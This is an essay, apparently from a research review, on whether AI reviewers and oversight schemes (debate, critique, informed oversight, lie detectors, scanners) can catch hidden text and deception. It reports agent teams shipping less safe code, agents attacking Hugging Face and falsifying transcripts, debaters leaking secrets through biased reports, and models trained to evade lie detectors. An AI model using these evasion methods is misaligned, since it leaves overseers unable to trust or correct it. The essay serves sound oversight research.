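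Later studies also found that judges favour their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared how different judges treated the same family, to separate favouritism from the family's real quality. Judges gave their own family between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did. They could also predict text from their own family more easily, which may explain much of the effect. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places higher out of eight than other judges did.

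Some of the apparent favouritism may be ordinary error. A model that gets a hard question wrong is likely to accept the same wrong answer from anyone. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should compare how a judge treats its own wrong answers with how it treats those of an equally capable model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed the influence of writing style by having models judge lists of story requirements that they or other models had selected. The judges no longer preferred their own selections when they did not know who had made them, but they scored a selection higher when it was labelled as their own, even if the label was false.

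Khullar and colleagues, by contrast, found that telling a model it had written something did not by itself make the model more lenient. The studies used different tasks, so both results could be right. Hiding the author's identity from the reviewer and starting a new session is easy and guards against both possibilities. It doesn't prevent the two models from making the same mistakes, which matters more when the reviewer reports finding nothing. Even a reviewer with no bias toward the author's writing can overlook the same hidden instruction the author did.

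### When several agents share the work

The calculations for a second reviewer assume that each reviewer still does the whole job, but agents in a team may do less. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety target of catching at least 95% of cases, along with a cost target that made the safety target impossible to meet. In some runs one agent worked alone, and in others a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents, all using the same model.

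The teams usually built less safe programs. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. The difference was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A developer therefore cannot predict a team's behaviour from one agent's, or even from how the same team did on a different task.

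The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Teams tested the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced the single agents' average advantage across the models from 24 points to four. The link was much weaker in the news task, where it was consistent only for Opus 4.7.

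Adding reviewers did not reliably help. The researchers tried having the agents check each other's work, giving each programmer a separate reviewer, and having the manager review everything. They then repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it.

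These agents were all Claude models, and they were building software under conflicting goals, not searching for concealment. The result still suggests a risk for a marketplace that gives each file in a package to a different AI reviewer. One file could contain an ordinary-looking decoder, and another could contain a string that looks like data. Each reviewer could pass its own file, and nobody would run the decoder on the string. One reviewer should be responsible for the whole package, and some of the planted test items should have parts that look harmless separately.

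### Conditions for relying on an all-clear

An operator cannot make an all-clear certain, but can remove several common causes of a false one. Scanners should run before any language model does. In *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026), fixed rules caught all 27 planted defects in medical manuscripts and raised no false alarms on clean ones, while a language model with a single general prompt caught 11. The comparison favours the rules because some of the defects were barely detectable in the prose given to the model, but hidden characters are often just as hard for a model to detect. Material under review can also mislead an AI reviewer, for example through a comment with an instruction to approve the file. A scanner's findings should therefore go directly to the operator, so that the AI reviewer cannot leave them out.

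The AI reviewer should differ from the system that produced the material, preferably in both maker and design. Models from different makers can still miss the same things, so the best basis for choosing a reviewer is how little its misses overlap with the producing system's on the same planted items.

The reviewer and the system under review should be able to communicate only through the material itself, so they should not share a conversation, a memory or a folder that both can write to. The reviewer should also work on a copy and be unable to change the original file or the record of the review. Otherwise, a mistaken or compromised reviewer could destroy the evidence needed to discover its error.

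Operators have to test these barriers, because a system diagram can be wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a system for installing software. Agents had also made small-scale falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. An operator can look for such gaps by trying to pass a harmless marker from the system under review to the reviewer, and to alter a log entry using only the reviewer's permissions.

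The logs should record exactly what the reviewer received, which versions of the model and instructions it used, what the decoders produced and what the reviewer concluded. When researchers describe a new way of hiding text, the operator can use the logs to find every file that passed before the scanner could detect that method and check those files again.

A reviewer's test results also go out of date. Litvak notes that companies can update a model without changing its name, and that the two commercial reviewing tools did not show their version. An operator who planted 300 files in March may be using a different reviewer by June, so the operator has to keep planting files for as long as anyone relies on the all-clears.

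## What does this change in the case for scalable oversight?

The usual argument that people can oversee AI systems more capable than themselves has four steps:

1. Checking work is easier than producing it. Someone who could not have written a program may still be able to tell whether it works.
2. When the work is too difficult for a person to check alone, an AI helper can point to specific flaws.
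3. A person can judge a flaw once a helper has pointed it out.
4. Human judgement can therefore anchor the whole system. Developers can reward a strong model for work in which no helper finds a flaw that a person accepts as real.

Hidden text breaks the third step, because a helper can point to the exact place in a file and a person looking at an ordinary screen will still see nothing. How much this weakens the argument depends on whether some tool can show the person what the helper found.

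### Critique and debate

In the simplest version of the argument, the helper writes a critique. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a summary gives a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the kingdom is in a video game. A reader can check which is right by looking at the story.

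People found about 50% more flaws with the models' critiques than without them. When the summaries were deliberately misleading, people with critiques found the planted flaw 50% more often. The researchers assume that judging the help is easier than judging the original work. For example, confirming a reported bug is usually easier than finding it.

A critique only helps with flaws that the model reports. Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that models' ability to explain flaws caught up with their ability to recognise flawed answers as the models grew. They concluded that large models may recognise flaws that they leave out of their critiques. Those models are long out of date, but in 2026 Guey and colleagues also found that models understood a hidden message and didn't mention it to the user.

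*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding an opponent, so that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge and each tries to win. In one of the paper's examples, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know about passports in advance, because each debater has a reason to raise whatever the other left out.

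Debate can also reduce a question to one a person can answer. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below a million, and Bob says her figure is wrong. Alice gives separate counts for the two halves of the range, and Bob says which one is wrong. They keep halving the disputed range, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge can test that number, so Alice wins if she has been honest, whatever Bob does.

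Debate relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which is not always true. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater hides a false step so well that the honest debater can only guess where it is, and so has no specific flaw to show the judge.

### Showing the judge the evidence

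Irving and colleagues note that debaters can reveal parts of something too large for the judge to read, but only if what they reveal "cannot be a lie". If it could be a lie, they compare the debate to arguing over whether a coin landed heads or tails when nobody uncovers the coin.

Invisible characters put the judge in a slightly worse position than the covered coin does. Suppose a CV contains a hidden instruction after the word "manager". Alice reports it, and Bob says the file is clean. The judge has no evidence for either side in the coin case, but here the CV looks clean on the screen, which supports Bob's lie.

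A trusted display tool solves this problem by printing the code points stored in the file at the place Alice names. If they spell "rank this candidate first", Bob loses, and the judge doesn't have to trust Alice or understand how the instruction got there.

An experiment by Irving and colleagues worked in a similar way. Two programs could see a whole handwritten digit, but the judge, a small neural network, could see only six of its pixels. When the six pixels were chosen at random, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each named a digit and then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, where a win meant beating all nine possible lies. The players could choose misleading pixels but could not change a pixel's colour, which would have made the pixels useless to the judge as evidence.

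The systems in the debate therefore must not control the display tool. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes what can happen if they do. An AI system plans actions by predicting what cameras will show, and some plans produce good pictures by tampering with the cameras. People watching the screens would approve, even though the system's prediction model contains the information that something is wrong. This risk is manageable for hidden characters, because a program that prints code points is short enough to inspect and can run on a separate machine.

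No display can do the same for steganography, because every character is already visible. Alice may claim that a letter beginning with "Hi" means "tonight". The tool can confirm that the letter begins with "Hi", but Bob doesn't dispute that. He can say that Alice made up the code, which would be easy to do for a single greeting. She would have a better case if one short rule turned fifty letters into sensible instructions, since that is unlikely to happen by chance. But she would need to know the rule, and if the hiding is perfectly secure, she can't find it from the letters alone. Measuring the steganographic gap could give the judge some evidence, because it tests what a message lets its reader do.

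### The informed oversight problem

The same difficulty arises when an overseer trains an AI system by rewarding its work. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the debate paper, called it the informed oversight problem. In *Informed oversight*, Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicat, 2016) explains it with an overseer who is smarter than the AI system.

The overseer wants pictures of cats with no hidden messages in them and rewards the AI system for the pictures it supplies. Because the overseer cannot tell a clean picture from one that contains a message, it must give both the same reward. The system can earn a high reward even when it hides a message, and a low reward gives it no reason to make clean pictures. If the system gains anything from sending messages, it will do better by sending them.

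Greater intelligence doesn't help the overseer here, because the system knows what it put into the picture and the overseer has only the picture. The reward has to estimate the picture's real value so well that the system cannot predict where the estimate will be wrong, but a system that knows about a hidden message can always predict one such error.

Taylor gives a cleaner version using a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. SHA-256, for example, turns any input into a string of 256 ones and zeros. Consider two things the overseer might want:

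- **A string made from an input that begins with 111.** The overseer cannot tell by looking at the string. However, the system can hand over the input, and anyone can run the function and compare the results.
- **A string that was not made that way, such as a random one.** The system could prove that it broke this rule by revealing the input. It has no comparable way to prove that it kept the rule.

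A commenter on Arbital's copy of the same article, *Informed oversight*, points out this difference and puts the cat pictures in the second case, where a short proof can show that something is bad but not that it is good. Likewise, no short proof can show that an output contains no hidden messages.

One possible solution is to let the overseer see how the system produced the picture. Taylor notes that the overseer must then understand something about how the system thinks. Probes of a model's activations are a partial attempt at this, but using the probes that Westphal and colleagues tested required knowing what kind of secret to look for.

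Another is to punish rare detections more heavily. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposes a penalty that rises as the chance of detection falls:

penalty = harm ÷ chance of detection

If a hidden message does 10 points of harm and the overseer detects one in 100 such messages, the penalty for a detected message is 1,000 points, so that the expected penalty (1,000 × 0.01 = 10 points) equals the harm. The method requires a good estimate of the chance of detection and a system that understands how the penalty works. A false alarm would also impose the 1,000-point penalty when there was no hidden message.

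A scanner is almost certain to detect invisible characters on its list, so an ordinary penalty is enough to discourage their use. But if a message is perfectly hidden in a picture, a reviewer is no more likely to flag that picture than a clean one, so penalties cannot discourage hiding.

### A perception gap is not a capability gap

The evidence on hidden text gives reason to hope that an overseer doesn't always have to be as capable as the system it oversees. A scanner detects an invisible character equally well whether a student or the most capable model inserted it.

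A small model can also oversee a larger one if it can read the larger model's private reasoning. In *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026), language models negotiated the sale of a used car. The seller knew that the transmission was failing and would cost about $6,000 to replace, but had instructions not to reveal it. A third model read the seller's private reasoning and warned the buyer when the seller was concealing something. This monitor had about 2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, while one of the sellers had 235 billion. Its warnings made buyers walk away more often.

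The monitor succeeded because it could read something the buyer could not. But weaker buyers often accepted a bad deal even after a warning, so telling buyers what they had missed did not guarantee a good decision. The researchers also checked only a sample of the monitor's warnings, so its miss rate is unknown.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied capability gaps directly. They had language models of different strengths play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight. They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess:

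chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

If the two ratings are equal, the overseer has a 50% chance of success. If the opponent is rated 400 points higher, the overseer's chance is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. The researchers gave each model separate ratings as overseer and as opponent in each game, then compared these with its general rating on a public chatbot leaderboard. The table gives their estimates of the overseer's chance of success when the opponent's general rating is 400 points higher.

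| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a secret enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The debate figure is hardly better than the figures for the other games, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The estimates also assume the best possible use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed, and three independent checks that each succeed 80% of the time will all succeed only 51% of the time.

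The games were fairly simple, the models playing them are now old, and the researchers told the opponents to deceive. Still, the numbers are far from what anyone would accept from a safety system.

The framework also helps explain why hidden characters are so much easier to catch. Engels and colleagues expect that in some tasks extra intelligence eventually brings no advantage, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. Hiding a listed character from a scanner seems to be an extreme case. A more capable model cannot change the code point of a zero width space, so its chance of success stays near zero. The researchers recommend looking for forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and the opponent gains little from being smarter, and scanning stored text fits that description well.

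The main objection is that a capable deceiver would not use a method that scanning is certain to catch. It would use harmful instructions in plain English or steganography instead. Scanning is still worth doing because it removes an easy and effective method, but it doesn't measure how well the overseer would do against the others.

A less obvious objection concerns the evidence for debate itself. In 2018, no AI system was better than people at most of the tasks that mattered, so Irving and colleagues proposed replacing "thinks better" with "knows more" by giving the debaters information that the judge lacked. Many later experiments did the same, for example by letting the debaters read a story that the judge could not see, which created something close to a perception gap.

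According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, debate did not significantly beat asking a weak model when both sides had the same information. In another study it cites, training the debaters improved the judge's accuracy by about 4%. Much of the evidence for debate therefore comes from cases where the judge lacked information. Success with hidden characters would be another such result and would add little to what researchers know about judges who have all the information but cannot follow the reasoning.

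### When people can see everything and still defer

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested people in roughly that position. The questions were about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and few participants knew much about any of them. The participants knew the model helping them was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with an OpenAI model and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by always accepting its first answer. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the discussion. Reading them made no significant difference overall, though it helped on the questions the model got wrong.

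The second study gave people more time and better sources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer to each question, and these answers were right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Participants scored 73% with the list and 74% without it. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

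Recchia and colleagues also reexamined an encouraging 2022 experiment in which people working with a model beat both the model alone and people alone. They found signs that part of this result came from people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy helps only when people know things the model doesn't, and that advantage shrinks as models improve. People never have this advantage with invisible characters on an ordinary screen.

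These models were weak by current standards, and the participants were strangers answering quiz questions, not professional reviewers. The results are still a problem for the third step of the argument, because the participants could read every word and look up every claim, and the extra checking mostly made them more confident in what the model had said.

A decoded instruction such as "rank this candidate first" is much easier to judge than a question of contract law, so the display tool is enough. A long decoded program is closer in difficulty to the legal question, and someone who depends on a model to explain it may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

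### Honest debaters who choose what to reveal

A debate that reaches the right verdict can still covertly influence the judge's view of another question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and one debater wins by presenting true evidence. The debater has more evidence than it needs, so it picks the evidence that suggests neglected maintenance. The judge comes away with a view on who is to blame, which nobody debated.

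Each statement here is true, so the opponent has nothing to refute. Even if lies are hard to defend, as Irving and colleagues claim, that doesn't protect against a debater who misleads with true statements.

Holland and colleagues prove a version of this in a model where a debater reports a probability in every round and a cross-examiner objects if a report is too far from the truth. The debater also holds a secret with two possible values. Its reports are all slightly too high if the secret has one value and all slightly too low if it has the other. Each error is small enough to pass as sampling noise, so the debater is about as likely to win as an honest one. But the errors add up over many rounds, and someone reading the transcript can work out the secret.

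The number of rounds needed depends on the inverse square of the error, so if the error is halved, the debater needs about four times as many rounds to reveal the same amount.

This is steganography inside the oversight process. The researchers suggest that the cross-examiner also look for errors that lean in one direction over a series of rounds. A check over 100 rounds could detect a steady error about a tenth the size of one detectable in a single round. The check takes the judge more work and catches only this way of hiding information. For example, a debater could use a pattern that averages to zero, which the check would not be designed to find.

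The researchers proved this for an idealised debate and did not test language models or human judges, so real debaters may not do it. Still, the proof shows that a correct verdict and a series of accurate statements are not enough to rule it out. Anyone who saves debate transcripts or trains other models on them therefore has a reason to examine the transcripts as well.

### When verdicts become a training signal

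Developers can use a reviewer's verdicts to train the model that produced the work, as well as to decide what happens to the work. A reviewer that misses 10% of deceptions will continue to do so as long as the deceptions stay the same. But training reinforces whatever earned a reward, including the deceptions the reviewer missed, so those can become more common and the miss rate can rise.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI agents used for safety research are under pressure to produce work that reviewers accept, their remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those that people are least likely to catch.

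Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this with a lie detector in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They created about 65,000 examples in which a user asks an AI assistant about awkward information it has, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks the assistant whether anything unusual has happened.

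The experiment had four stages:

1. The researchers used 5% of the examples to train the detector, a probe that reads the model's activations and estimates whether an answer is a lie.
2. They simulated a cheap reviewer who prefers lies, and an expensive one who prefers the truth and sees an answer only if the detector flags it.
3. They turned the reviewers' preferences into scores of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. In a direct comparison, an undetected lie beat the truth about 73% of the time and a detected one about 12% of the time.
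4. They trained Llama models on those preferences and measured how often the models lied.

Training can make a detector's misses a serious problem. A model earns 2 points for an undetected lie, −1 for a detected lie and 1 for telling the truth. Suppose the detector catches 70% of lies. A lie then earns an average of 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.1 points, much less than the truth does. But a model that learns which lies escape detection earns 2 points every time.

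Whether the models learned this depended heavily on the training method. One method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each question and reinforces those that score best, so the model can discover what works. The other, DPO, uses fixed pairs of answers written in advance. Cundy and Gleave give these results for three of the trained models on the same 100 questions:

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Trained model's answers that were lies |
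| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the lying rate rose abruptly once the detector caught fewer than about three quarters of lies. The trained models then lied more than 85% of the time, and the detector missed nearly all of their lies. With DPO, the lying rate rose gradually and stayed below 25% for realistic detectors.

With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty for moving too far from the original model brought lying close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. Some of those answers followed a strange fixed template that a human reader would probably have noticed.

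In July 2026, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of up to 405 billion parameters (*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*). They used a method similar to GRPO and kept every model about equally close to its starting point. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The trend was similar but noisier for Qwen models.

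This is encouraging, because oversight might easily have become harder as the models grew. The researchers' analysis suggests that larger models lied less partly because they were more honest before the last stage of training, which kept them close to where they had started. Still, an undetected lie in one out of seven answers is a poor result for a detector that initially caught 99%. The researchers also ran few experiments with the largest model.

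The researchers found that they could train without the expensive reviewer by penalising every answer the detector flagged. For a large Llama model, undetected lies stayed at roughly 10% to 20% when the detector caught at least 90% of lies. But false alarms matter more under this approach, because each one penalises the model for telling the truth.

False alarms rose sharply when the detector was trained on different material from the text it was checking. When set to catch 90% of lies, a detector trained on another set of questions wrongly flagged more than 30% of the Qwen models' truthful answers. In another test, the detector was trained on other models' answers and then applied to an 8-billion-parameter model's own answers. At its most sensitive settings, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones. A company that tests a detector on one kind of text and uses it on another could badly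 misjudge how well it works.

Every lie in the two studies contradicted something in the conversation, so a careful reader with the whole conversation could have caught it. Neither study therefore tested deception that humans cannot perceive. The researchers also did not test models that reason at length before answering, as most leading models now do. The studies are better evidence about how a detector's misses affect training than about hidden text.

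Training against a detector risks teaching a model to hide its deceptions in ways the detector does not cover. For a scanner with a fixed list of invisible characters, the immediate result may be harmless, because the model can avoid a penalty only by no longer using those characters. This solves the problem if the model has no other reason to conceal anything. Otherwise, training has removed only the methods that people could detect most easily.

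Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping at least one additional monitor out of training. They also recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, fixed training examples where possible, and a strong penalty for moving away from a model known to be honest. A developer who trains a coding model with a scanner could apply the first recommendation by not penalizing some methods of concealment during training, then testing the finished model for them. If the model uses those methods more often as the scanner's reports fall to zero, the training has probably changed how the model conceals things without stopping it from doing so.
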